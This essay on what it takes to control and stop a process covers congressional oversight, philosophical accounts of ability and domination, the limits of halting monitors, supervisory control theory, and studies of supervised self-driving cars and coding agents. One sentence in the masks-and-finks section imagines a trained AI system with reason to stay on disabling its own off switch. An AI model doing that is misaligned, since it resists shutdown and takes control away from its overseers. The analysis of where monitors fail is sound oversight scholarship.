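In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz answered critics who complained that the United States Congress rarely investigated the federal agencies it was supposed to supervise. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In *police-patrol* oversight, members of Congress examine a sample of what the agencies do, looking for violations of Congress's intent. In *fire-alarm* oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups scrutinize an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer fire-alarm oversight, which takes less of their time, and that critics had mistaken this preference for neglect.

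Fire-alarm oversight leaves the monitoring to other people, much as the daydreaming driver leaves it to her alarm. It therefore depends on whether those people notice what is going on and complain, and whether Congress then acts. An industry with lawyers in Washington will probably notice a regulation that costs it millions, but a hundred million people who each lose two dollars a year probably won't, and few would write to Congress if they did.

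If Congress has not punished an agency for ten years, several possible reasons could explain it, and they have very different implications for whether Congress controls the agency.

| Why there have been no sanctions | If Congress came to want something else |
|---|---|
| The agency expects punishment and avoids it | The agency would change course by itself |
| The agency already wants what Congress wants | The agency would carry on until Congress corrected it |
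| Nobody tells Congress what the agency is doing | The agency would carry on |
| Congress is unable or unwilling to punish it | The agency would carry on |

In the first case, Congress may have nearly complete control, provided the agency judges Congress's wishes correctly. In the second it has virtual control, and in the last two it has none, at least for now. Yet the record of sanctions is the same in all four. A long list of sanctions would also be inconclusive, because it would show that Congress can punish the agency but also that the threat has often failed.

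A more informative test would be what the agency does when Congress changes its mind, for example after an election brings new members onto the relevant committee. This test is still imperfect, because the same election may have changed the agency's leadership. And if the agency changes course on its own, one still has to find out whether it feared Congress or was persuaded.

### Does every passenger control the train?

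Accounts of this kind may imply that control is everywhere. Any passenger on a train with emergency handles can cause it to stop. If the power to interrupt a process were enough for control over it, a train with 300 passengers would have at least 301 controllers, including the driver. Yair Levy's condition seems to have this result, as it did for the passenger within reach of the handbrake.

A capacity theorist could say that control requires a power to adjust the process. The driver can slow down for a bend or stop at a station, whereas a passenger can only stop the train wherever it is. The theorist could instead require readiness to use the power, which most passengers lack because they are reading or asleep. But a retired engineer who watched the speed all the way, willing to pull the handle if the train went too fast, would be ready, and he still doesn't seem to be controlling the train.

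It may be more exact to say that he has some control over whether the train makes an emergency stop, as does everyone else on board who is awake. None of them controls its speed, route or arrival time, all of which "control over the train" suggests. Understood this way, the emergency handle is a problem for anyone who infers control of a whole process from control of one feature, but not for the view that an unused power can give someone control of that feature.

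Republicans face their own version of the objection, because a passenger who can stop the train can interfere with everyone else's journey. They can reply that he can't do so with impunity, since other people would see him and he would probably have to pay a fine. Lovett and Pettit ask for only enough protection that people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference, and train passengers don't defer to one another out of fear that someone will pull the handle.

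### Could any large enough group dominate anyone?

The objection from coalitions is harder to answer. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though none could do it alone. If the first master is eager to interfere and the other two are kind, each kind master has the slave in her power, because he is safe only until she changes her mind. If all three are kind, Simpson argues that they still dominate the slave together, since it would still be sensible for him to stay on good terms with them.

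Simpson's realistic example is a Dalit, a member of the castes once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, mobs lynched Dalits for this. In the example, all the villagers have since rejected caste, and the man is safe only because of what they believe. Republicans say that a master's good will does not make his slave free, so it is unclear why the villagers' good will should make the Dalit free. Everyone who lives among other people, including kings and generals, depends on their good will in the same way, so if Simpson is right, nobody is free in the republican sense.

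A republican might answer that three people who have no plan to act together have no power as a group. Kolodny's test supports this. On that test, someone has the power to interfere if he would succeed if he tried, with everyone else's will held fixed. When all three masters are kind, none of them passes. Simpson objects that the test overlooks powers that people have only together. Suppose holidaymakers on a beach see a swimmer in trouble whom they could reach by forming a chain. If one of them asks "Can we save him?", the answer seems to be yes, though no chain exists yet and nobody could save him alone. Simpson therefore also tests what would happen if all the members of a group tried together.

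He also thinks that republicans need such powers themselves. The state protects citizens from one another, but it could also dominate them. Republicans say it does not dominate them if the people control it through elections and, in the last resort, through their ability to resist. No citizen could overthrow a government alone, and the people are not an organized agent like a company. Their ultimate control over the state is an unused power that belongs to a group that has not yet formed. *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett 2019) sets out the same dilemma. If the mere possibility of acting together gives people such a power, countless groups dominate us. If it does not, the people seem unable to control the state.

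One reply is that domination by possible coalitions is not very serious. Simpson answers that it seems remote mainly to people in stable, prosperous countries, and that even there minorities know how quickly a crowd can form. Another reply is that disapproval restrains people without anyone having to decide to enforce it. Simpson points out that disapproval prevents only some thefts and even fewer murders, so other people must also be willing to impose penalties.

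Pettit's own reply distinguishes between its being possible *for* some agent to interfere with a person and its being possible only *that* such an agent will come to exist. He counts only the first as domination and treats the second as a risk, which should worry her in proportion to its likelihood. On this view, a group has the power to interfere only if its members know that they would have one another's support. Pettit imagines walking into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate the newcomer before anyone speaks if they all know that they would back one another, but not if each is just as hostile but doesn't know how the others feel.

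Pettit reports Kolodny's objection that this sort of ignorance is hardly an external constraint, and that people are likely to discover their power. Pettit thinks the first point is irrelevant. He accepts the second, but says it shows only that domination is likely to arise. The first point seems more serious than he allows, because republicans usually insist that something outside the powerful must restrain them. In the second café, the newcomer is protected only because the customers have not yet talked to each other.

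Still, Pettit's condition offers republicans a way out of the dilemma. Citizens with a tradition of protest may know that many others would join them against a lawless government, while three strangers in the street have no such knowledge of one another. The citizens can therefore have a power that the strangers lack, even when neither group is acting.

The drawback is that a group's good will now counts as protection from domination, while an individual's does not. The villagers' good will protects the Dalit, but the kind master's does not protect his slave. This difference has some justification, because a master needs nobody's help, whereas a villager who turned against the Dalit would need allies among people who would refuse. But a rumour might turn many villagers at once, and then nothing outside the group would stop them. Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying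 on other people's civic virtue. That is hard to deny about safety, even if one disputes it about freedom.

The requirement of shared knowledge is more convincing as a condition on *control*. Suppose a million citizens would each resist a coup if the others did, but each thinks he is alone. They can't stop a coup that evening, but they might be able to the next day if a large demonstration showed them how many they were, so a usurper would have reason to ban demonstrations first.

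## What it takes to be able to stop a process in time

The million citizens who each think they are alone could, in one sense, stop the coup, though not that evening. Many people with a standing power to stop a process are in a similar but less extreme position. They could stop it under the right conditions, but whether they could stop it today, before it does any harm, also depends on what they know, who would obey them and how fast the process moves.

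### Being able in general and being able now

Haji and Hebert's distinction between a general ability to do something and a specific ability to do it here and now also applies to stopping a process. A person on standby needs the specific ability. An engineer who knows how to shut down a turbine but is on holiday in Portugal can't shut it down this afternoon.

Abilities also differ in range. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), Simon Kittle calls an ability *global* if a person can exercise it in a wide range of circumstances and *local* if the range is narrow. A driver whose handbrake holds the car on a gentle slope but slips on a steep one has a rather local ability to stop.

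Mele distinguishes *simple* from *intentional* abilities. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it in the simple sense, since she did, but she had no control over the result. Similarly, a new operator in a control room with forty unlabelled switches might stop a pump by flicking the right one by luck. She had the simple ability to stop it, but nobody should have relied on her to do so. To have the intentional ability, she would need to know which switch to use, and knowing this would help little unless she could also find out that the pump was overheating.

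If an operator can reach a pump's switch herself, a rule against touching it doesn't remove her power to stop the pump, though it may make her hesitate. But if she has to phone a technician and tell him to flip the switch, her power to stop the pump depends on her authority. A technician who thinks she has no right to give the order may ignore it, and then she can't stop the pump.

It is less clear whether being able to stop a process requires being willing to stop it. On the *conditional analysis* of ability, a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. An unwilling driver with good brakes passes this test, which fits the view that he is in control and chooses not to brake. However, a sleeping driver seems to pass it too, because if she were trying to brake, she would presumably be awake. So the analysis should probably also require that the person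 be able to try.

People who depend on the person on standby also need to know whether she *would* try to stop the process, which often depends on how disruptive stopping would be. An operator may stop a conveyor belt at the first odd noise but wait for proof before shutting down a steelworks that takes a week to restart. Her reluctance to shut down the steelworks doesn't prevent her from acting, but it delays her.

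### Masks and finks

Philosophers also apply the conditional analysis to the dispositions of objects. A fragile glass, on this view, is one that would break if someone struck it. They have found two ways in which the truth of such a conditional can fail to match whether the object has the power, and both can affect the ability to stop a process.

A *mask* keeps a power from taking effect but doesn't remove it. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone dropped the box. Similarly, a bottle that has rolled under the brake pedal masks the driver's power to stop. Her brakes and her leg work, but the pedal won't go down.

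A *fink* gives something a power, or takes one away, just when that power would be triggered. The name comes from the philosopher C. B. Martin's example of an "electro-fink". A wire is live when it has the power to pass current into a conductor that touches it. The electro-fink senses when a conductor touches a dead wire and instantly makes the wire live. Until then the wire is dead, yet current would flow if a conductor touched it. In reverse, the device leaves a wire live until a conductor touches it, then instantly makes it dead, so nobody who touches the wire gets a shock.

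Mele's demon, who would paralyse the coasting driver as soon as he decided to brake, is a fink of this reverse kind. A more ordinary example is an employee who cuts the telephone line when he sees an inspector reach for the phone. A trained AI system that had reason to stay on and the means to disable its off switch could in principle do the same.

Whether the driver's brakes are masked or finked matters for a theory of powers, because only masked brakes keep their power to stop the car. It hardly matters to a cyclist in front of the car, who needs to know whether the car would stop if the driver tried to stop it. The same seems true of anyone who wants to know whether she controls the process. A power that appears only when she needs it may be just as good as one that was there all along. Many cars, for example, add braking force when the driver stamps on the pedal. The surgeon who would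 have dampened Jillian's panic is a helpful fink of the same sort.

The distinction also matters when someone tests whether a stop works. An inspector who examines the brakes in a garage will miss the bottle unless she also looks around the driver's feet. She could examine everything in the car and still miss the demon, because it does nothing until the driver decides to brake.

### A stop that nobody has tried

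Suppose a factory has had an emergency button for ten years and nobody has ever pressed it. Those ten years are not evidence that the button works, because they would have passed in the same way if its wire had come loose on the first day. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The manager has only indirect evidence, from the design, the installer's competence and the record of similar buttons elsewhere. This can be good evidence, but it becomes weaker as the parts age.

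Testing the button is better, though it takes many tests to show that it is very reliable. If the button works in each of *n* independent tests, the manager can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After thirty successes in a row, the button might still fail almost one time in ten.

The tests may also differ from an emergency. Staff usually press the button when conditions are normal and everyone expects it. In an emergency, whatever made the process go wrong may also have disabled the stop, as when a fire burns through the cable. Because stopping the machinery is expensive, people are tempted to check only that the button sends a signal, which leaves the valve or motor brake untested.

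Nineteenth-century railway engineers found a good answer to the problem of the burnt cable when they developed the automatic air brake. Pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes *off*, so the train stops if the pipe bursts or the carriages separate. Many failures of the braking system therefore stop the train. This design is safer only if an unplanned stop does less harm than a train without brakes.

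### Detection, decision, delivery and halting

Even a perfectly reliable stop can come too late. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. They point out that the loop can fail because a sensor reports a change late, because an action comes at the wrong time, or because there is too little time to react. For someone who wants to stop a process, it helps to divide the intervention in two, since getting the command to the process is one thing and bringing the process to rest is another. The condition is then:

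time to detect + time to decide + time to deliver + time to halt < time to the point of no return

Detection and the time to the point of no return both start when the trouble begins, and each stage after detection starts when the one before it ends. The point of no return is the moment after which even an instantaneous halt would not prevent the outcome. Since real halts take time, the last useful moment to press the button comes before that point, and the last useful moment to notice the trouble comes earlier still.

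A driver travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) takes 1.5 seconds to notice an obstacle, decide to brake and press the pedal, and the car covers 30 metres in that time. The brakes then reduce its speed by 7 metres per second every second. A car braking at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), which here is 400/14, or about 29 metres. The driver therefore needs about 59 metres to stop, and hits an obstacle that appears 50 metres ahead.

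The driver doesn't have enough room to stop, though nothing is wrong with her or the brakes and no mask or fink is involved. She could have stopped if she had reacted in just over one second, or if she had been driving at a little under 18 metres per second. So her power to stop for this obstacle depended partly on a speed she chose before she saw it.

She still has 20 metres in which to brake, so she hits the obstacle at about 11 metres per second, when the car has only 30% of its original kinetic energy. Her power to interrupt the car's movement is too slow to prevent a collision, but it gives her some control over how bad the collision is. Her power to adjust the car's course may be quick enough for her to steer round the obstacle.

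The 1.5-second figure assumes that she is watching the road, and people who have had nothing to do for a long time may take longer. When a person checks a process only occasionally, detection can easily be the slowest stage. Suppose a supervisor checks a process every 10 minutes, and a fault does irreversible harm 4 minutes after it starts. If the fault is equally likely to start at any moment between checks, there is a 40% chance that the next check comes within 4 minutes.

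That 40% is an upper limit, because it allows no time for deciding, delivering the command and halting. If these take a minute, she has to look within the first 3 minutes, and her chance falls to 30%. She may also fail to recognize the fault when she looks, and her next look always comes too late. If she recognizes it nine times in ten, then even with an instant halt her chance is 0.9 × 40%, or 36%.

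Looking more often improves her chances. If she looked every 2 minutes, she would look twice within the 4 minutes, and with an instant halt she would catch the fault 99% of the time, provided that her misses were independent of each other. Often they aren't, since a stuck gauge, for example, would give a false reading both times.

These calculations also assume that the timing of the fault is unrelated to her timetable. A thief who knows when the guard makes his rounds can start as soon as the guard has passed, and then the chance of catching him is zero. If the guard came round at random, on average every 10 minutes, the chance of his appearing within any given 4 minutes would be 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about 33%. Random rounds are therefore slightly worse than fixed ones against accidents, where the chance was 40%, but much better against thieves who know the schedule.

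Shepherd measures how much control a person has by the proportion of suitable circumstances in which she would succeed. If the circumstances are faults that start at random times, the supervisor's degree of control over whether a fault does harm is at most 36%. Saying only that she can stop the process would be misleading, even though she can stop it whenever she is looking at it.

### How late can a person cancel a movement?

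The time condition also applies to a person's power over her own body. In 2016, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues studied how late people can cancel a movement they have begun to prepare. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, participants played a game against a computer. After a green light came on, they waited about two seconds and could then press a button on the floor with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light came on to signal them to stop.

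In the first phase, the red light came on at random times. The researchers recorded the participants' brain activity and used the recordings to train a program to detect the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements. The program could then predict, imperfectly, whether and when someone would press the button. In the next phase, it used these predictions to turn on the red light.

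Participants could often still cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* reports that they could do so if the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started, but not if it came on later. *Probing for Intentions* reports that Matsuhashi and Hallett, who also interrupted people with a signal as they were about to act, put the point of no return later, at about 130 milliseconds before the movement.

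These numbers measure how early a signal has to arrive for a participant to stop in time. Part of the 200 milliseconds, and perhaps most of it, may be the time she needs to see the red light and decide to stop. If she changed her mind without waiting for a light, she might be able to hold back later than that.

The point of no return may also be better described as a state of the body than as a time. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* discusses experiments in which people's muscles had already become active, yet they still stopped before they visibly moved. A movement followed only if the muscle activity passed a certain level. The study itself found a similar threshold in the force that participants applied to sensors. The body may reach such a threshold sooner on one occasion than on another. According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, the timing probably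 does vary from trial to trial, and it may be impossible to tell in a single trial when the point has passed.

For the same reason, the review warns against using brain signals to trigger any critical action before the person moves. A machine that acted as soon as it detected that she was preparing to move would save a little time but take away her last chance to reconsider.

The program in this experiment resembles Black, who waits for a sign of what Jones is going to do. But Frankfurt needed a sign that never misleads, and the readiness potential can mislead, since people can show it and then hold back. The results also raise a small difficulty for Yair Levy, who requires that a person be able to stop a movement intentionally while she is making it. When her foot starts to move, it may already be too late for her to respond to a reason to stop. Levy could reply that his condition applies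 to the whole action, which lasts longer than a fifth of a second.

### What halting alone can secure

Even if a stop always works and always comes in time, there are many outcomes that nobody could secure with it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved a general result about monitors that check each step a program is about to take and terminate the program if the step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections are monitors of this kind.

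Schneider represents a run of a program as a finite or infinite sequence of steps and asks which rules a monitor can enforce. The monitor sees only the actual run, so it can enforce a rule only if whether a run complies depends on that run alone. This excludes rules about what an outsider could infer from the program's behaviour, because those inferences depend on what the program would have done in other runs.

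The monitor also has no access to the program's future steps. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor must reject a run as soon as it breaks the rule, even if later steps would have made the run comply. Let *P*(*τ*) mean that the run *τ* obeys the rule. If *P*(*τ*) is false for some finite run *τ*, then *P*(*τσ*) must be false for every continuation *σ*. Finally, the monitor has to act at some particular step, so any forbidden run must already be forbidden after finitely many steps.

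Rules that meet these conditions are called *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens. Schneider proved that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce nothing but safety properties. A *liveness* property, by contrast, requires that something good eventually happens.

One of Schneider's examples is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent him from doing anything except delivering the goods, but it can't make him deliver them. If he stops, he has broken no rule that the monitor could enforce. The passenger who can reach only the handbrake is in a similar position. If she is quick enough, she can ensure the car never goes too fast, but she can't ensure it ever arrives. This may be why it seems wrong to say she controls the descent, although she does have some control over the car's speed.

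The theorem makes it easy to be too cautious, because a monitor that enforces a stricter rule than necessary still enforces the original one. The strictest possible rule prevents the program from doing anything.

Even some safety properties are ones such a monitor can't enforce. Suppose the rule is that nobody may wait more than 30 seconds for a file. The monitor can halt the program, but time keeps passing, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the limit is stated in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program, though that doesn't help the person waiting for the file.

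Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule that forbids anyone to log in for three units of time after a failure, because it can refuse each attempt. It cannot enforce a rule that requires the system to answer every request within three units of time, because the system might still answer until the clock ticks for the fourth time, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick. They prove that, roughly, a monitor can enforce a rule if and only if a computer can check the rule, a system that has done nothing obeys it, and every violation comes about through an action that the monitor can prevent.

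### What editing adds

A monitor that can also change what a program does can enforce more policies than one that can only halt it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), study monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. One of their examples is the rule that a program which does anything must eventually carry out an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce this rule. If it lets the first action through, the program may never carry out the audit, and if it halts the program, it may stop one that would have done so.

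An editing monitor can hold back the program's actions while responding to the program as if they had taken effect. It releases them, all at once, only once the program has carried out the audit. Databases handle transactions similarly, keeping changes provisional until all of them are complete.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that editing monitors can enforce every *renewal* property that meets the same basic requirements about checking and doing nothing. A renewal property is a rule that an endless run obeys exactly when the run so far obeys it at infinitely many points. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not a renewal property, because a program can always open a new file before it closes the last one. It then closes every file eventually, although there is never a moment when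 all of them are closed.

Schneider had considered monitors that signal a program to replace a forbidden step instead of terminating the program, and concluded that adding this option would not widen the range of enforceable rules. The two results are compatible because an editing monitor's extra power comes largely from waiting to see how a series of actions ends before letting any of them through.

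However, some actions can't be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and needs a reply before it can continue. The monitor cannot simulate sending the email and determine later whether it should have been sent. Similarly, nobody can hold back a car's movement for a minute while deciding whether it should move.

### Events that a supervisor cannot prevent

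A factory supervisor faces a broader version of the problem, because she cannot prevent machines from breaking down. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), Ramadge and Wonham asked when a supervisor who can prevent only some events can keep a process within given limits.

Let *L* be the set of all sequences of events that the process can produce, and let *K* be the sequences that the supervisor wants to allow. Write Σᵤ for the events that she cannot prevent. *K* is *controllable* if

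K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

Here K̄ is the set of all beginnings of sequences in *K*, and K̄Σᵤ is the set of those beginnings, each followed by one unpreventable event. The intersection with *L* keeps only those that can really occur. The condition holds when all of these are still beginnings of allowed sequences, so if the process has stayed within the limits so far, no unpreventable event can take it outside them. Ramadge and Wonham proved that, provided *K* is not empty and contains all its own beginnings, a supervisor can confine the process to exactly *K* if and only if *K* is controllable.

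They illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door admits only the cat or only the mouse, and the supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. She wants to give the animals as much freedom as possible, but they must never be in the same room and must always be able to get back to where they started. The solution is to open a door for each of them at first. If the cat leaves its room first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in, and the cat can roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, she shuts the cat in and lets the mouse into only the rooms from which it can return.

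So she shuts doors while the animals are still far apart. If she waited until the cat and mouse were on opposite sides of the door she can't shut, it would be too late. Ramadge and Wonham show that when the set of sequences she would like to allow is not controllable, it still contains a largest controllable subset. That subset may be empty, in which case she can't safely allow anything.

Suppose, similarly, that the driver who saw an obstacle at 50 metres is on a winding road where she can never see further than that, and has to rely on her brakes. If she drives at 20 metres per second, an obstacle might appear at any moment and she would be unable to avoid hitting it. The sequences in which she drives at that speed and happens to meet nothing are harmless but not controllable. To be sure she can stop in time, she has to stay below about 18 metres per second, even when the road is empty.

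A driver who coasts down a steep hill without braking may soon be going too fast to stop for whatever is round the next bend. This complicates the capacity view. The view may still be right that an unused power to intervene is enough for control at a given moment, but on some roads a driver can't leave that power unused for long without losing it.

### When halting is the harm

All these results assume that the process can safely end wherever the monitor stops it. Schneider's conditions require that if a run is acceptable, each of its beginnings is acceptable too. This is reasonable for many programs, but not for an aircraft in flight. Shutting down the engines at 10,000 metres creates an emergency, even on a flight that would otherwise have landed safely. A monitor that could only switch off the engines therefore could not enforce the rule that the aircraft must land safely, however quick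 and reliable it was.

Stopping a process can do more harm at some times than at others. An airliner whose engines stop at cruising height can glide for some time, and its pilots may reach an airport, but they have very little time if the engines stop just after take-off. Before each take-off, pilots calculate a speed called V1. Up to that speed, they can abandon the take-off and stop on the remaining runway. Above it, they normally continue even if an engine fails, because trying to stop would probably be more dangerous than flying. V1 is therefore the point after which they can no longer count on stopping safely, and they have to know it in advance because they won't have time to calculate it when an engine fails.

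In other cases, halting one part of a process leaves the dangerous part running. Operators can stop the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor within seconds, but they have to keep cooling the fuel because it continues to produce heat. A bank that stops a transfer after taking money from one account but before paying it into the other makes matters worse, unless it can reverse the withdrawal. A passenger who pulls the emergency handle on a burning train may stop it in a tunnel, where it is hard to get everyone out. On some newer trains, the driver can therefore override the handle and continue to a safer place.

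Railway air brakes are designed to stop the train if the braking system fails, but the same design would be disastrous for aircraft engines. When something goes wrong in flight, pilots need to reach a state in which it is safe to stop, so they must be able to adjust the flight while it continues. A person who could only shut down the engines could interrupt the flight at any time from take-off to landing, but would almost never have a good reason to do so.

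## How well people on standby intervene

Even a stop that works in time needs someone to use it. In the 1940s, psychologists began to measure how reliably people do so, after radar operators searching for submarines were found to miss signals on their screens. Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a blank clock face for two hours. A pointer moved round it in small regular steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. The volunteers only had to respond to these double jumps, but they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour, even though the task had not become harder.

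In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation gives people more standby work. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to an operator, who has to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. Mackworth had shown that people watch badly when almost nothing happens. An operator who rarely runs the process by hand also loses the skill she needs to take it over, so a more reliable machine may leave her less prepared when it fails.

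### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, using cars that could almost drive themselves. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later used video of 76 of these drivers to time their reactions, in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

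Each driver sat at the wheel of a Volvo near Gothenburg and followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 kilometres per hour. The Volvo appeared to steer and keep its distance by itself, with a safety driver in the back seat. The researchers had told the drivers to supervise it throughout and to intervene when necessary, for example for an object in the lane. Sixty of them had received detailed classroom training on what the car could not do. Drivers who kept looking away from the road got a reminder on the dashboard.

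At the end of the half hour, the drivers came to a garbage bag or an inflatable car in the lane. They could first see it from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before they would reach it, but then the car in front hid it. When they were about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, away, the car in front swerved out of the lane. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. At that speed, 60 metres is barely enough to stop in but enough to steer round a bag.

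Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object, even though only one of the 76 looked away from the road during the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never started to steer.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference to whether they crashed or when they began to steer. Nine of the 30 who had to hold it crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to. Among the 60 drivers whom Pipkorn and colleagues compared directly, those who had to hold the wheel typically began to steer 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, and the others 1.6 seconds before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Holding the wheel might still help in other emergencies, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way.

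Trust made a much bigger difference. After the event, the drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to deal with it. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did. The drivers already knew whether they had crashed, which may have affected their ratings. But in interviews, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, even though the researchers had told them otherwise.

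Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle fills more of the driver's view. Someone driving manually brakes or steers when it grows faster than she expects. A driver who thinks the car will avoid the obstacle waits longer for it to act. By the time she realizes that it won't, she may have less than a second left. This fits the results, but it can't be the full explanation, because about 70% of those who crashed had also paid little attention to the road during the previous half hour.

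These drivers pose a difficulty for the causal control view. Some of them apparently watched the road and kept deciding not to intervene, just as the coasting driver does, until they hit the obstacle. But the coasting driver knows that nobody else will brake. Watching a process makes someone ready to intervene only if she has a roughly correct idea of what it will do without her. Victor and colleagues similarly concluded that being engaged in driving depends on understanding the need to act as well as on looking at the threat.

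### When the car asks for help

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It’s about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, repeated the experiment with the inflatable car, but told 33 drivers that they did not have to supervise the Volvo. They could read or use their phones until a tone and a dashboard message signalled them to take over. This request came either 18 or 9 seconds before they would reach the obstacle, and in both cases before the car in front moved out of the way. The drivers had to press two buttons on the steering wheel to take control.

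When the request to take over came, none of the 33 drivers had their hands on the wheel, and 17 were looking at what they had been doing instead of driving. One had both feet up on the seat. On average, they touched the wheel after 2.7 seconds and took control after about 5. All 33 took over in time and steered round the obstacle.

Much of this success was probably due to the timing. In earlier simulator studies, the request usually came when the hazard appeared, so drivers had to take hold of the wheel and avoid the hazard at the same time. With 5 or 7 seconds to do both, they steered later and more sharply than people who had been driving all along. The drivers in Gothenburg had already taken the wheel when the hazard appeared. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes another test-track experiment, in which all 17 drivers took over after a similar request and drove through a lane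 marked with cones without hitting any. That test was easier, and the drivers had driven through the cones before.

Leaving the steering to drivers could also have helped. Another 15 drivers in the 2022 experiment used ordinary cruise control, which kept their distance but did not steer. None of them crashed, even though they got no warning. Of the 30 drivers who met the inflatable car while supervising the more capable system, 8 hit it. If each of the 15 had run the same risk, the chance of them all avoiding it would have been only about 1%.

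Both successful groups knew that they had to avoid the obstacle themselves. The drivers with cruise control knew it because they had been steering all along, and the others because the car had just told them. The groups were small, though, and even 33 successes out of 33 are compatible with a crash rate of up to 9%. The participants were also Volvo employees on an otherwise empty track. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* also found a delay, this time in a simulator. People who supervised a car that steered and kept its speed reacted to hazards later than people who drove it themselves.

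A takeover request can only help if something detects in time that the car needs help. In the experiment, the researchers knew where the obstacle was and when to send the request. A real car may fail because it has not correctly identified what is in front of it, and so it may not send a request in time.

### The collision in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a second-by-second account of what happened.

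The car was travelling at 45 miles per hour. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The software tracked her from then on, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted where she was going. When it determined that a collision was imminent, its design did not allow it to brake hard. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving, and relied on the operator instead.

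The operator was looking down towards her phone, which she had put near the bottom of the centre console. According to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. According to *Blind Spot*, an article about the crash, the car alerted the operator only once, about 0.2 seconds before the impact. The drivers in Gothenburg needed almost 0.8 seconds just to glance at the dashboard after a request.

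The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it also called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works, and criticized Uber for doing too little to prevent it. Fortune reported that Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

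The operator could have braked at any point, but for most of those 5.6 seconds she did not know she needed to. Unlike her, the drivers who waited were watching the bag. A camera that checks where people are looking might have flagged her, but it would not have flagged most of those drivers.

### Do people override algorithms when they should?

People who review an algorithm's recommendations can intervene badly even though they often have minutes or days to act, while drivers have only seconds. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates that, among American judges who decided on bail with the help of an algorithm, 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and the other 10% did better. It also estimates that most of the judges' overrides were no better than chance.

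De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report a more encouraging result in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Staff at an American child-welfare hotline used a tool that scored the risk to each child, and for a time a software fault made some of the scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation. Perhaps this was because they could compare the score with information from the call itself.

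Counting overrides would not have revealed this difference, because frequent overrides may make decisions worse, and a judge may never override simply because the algorithm is good. The hotline study is informative because the researchers knew which scores were wrong and could see how people responded to them.

### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Someone who oversees an AI agent may have to judge hundreds of small steps in a day. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before acting unless the user had told it not to. Users could also interrupt it while it worked.

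Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between one instruction and the next pause), compared with about 5% for new users.

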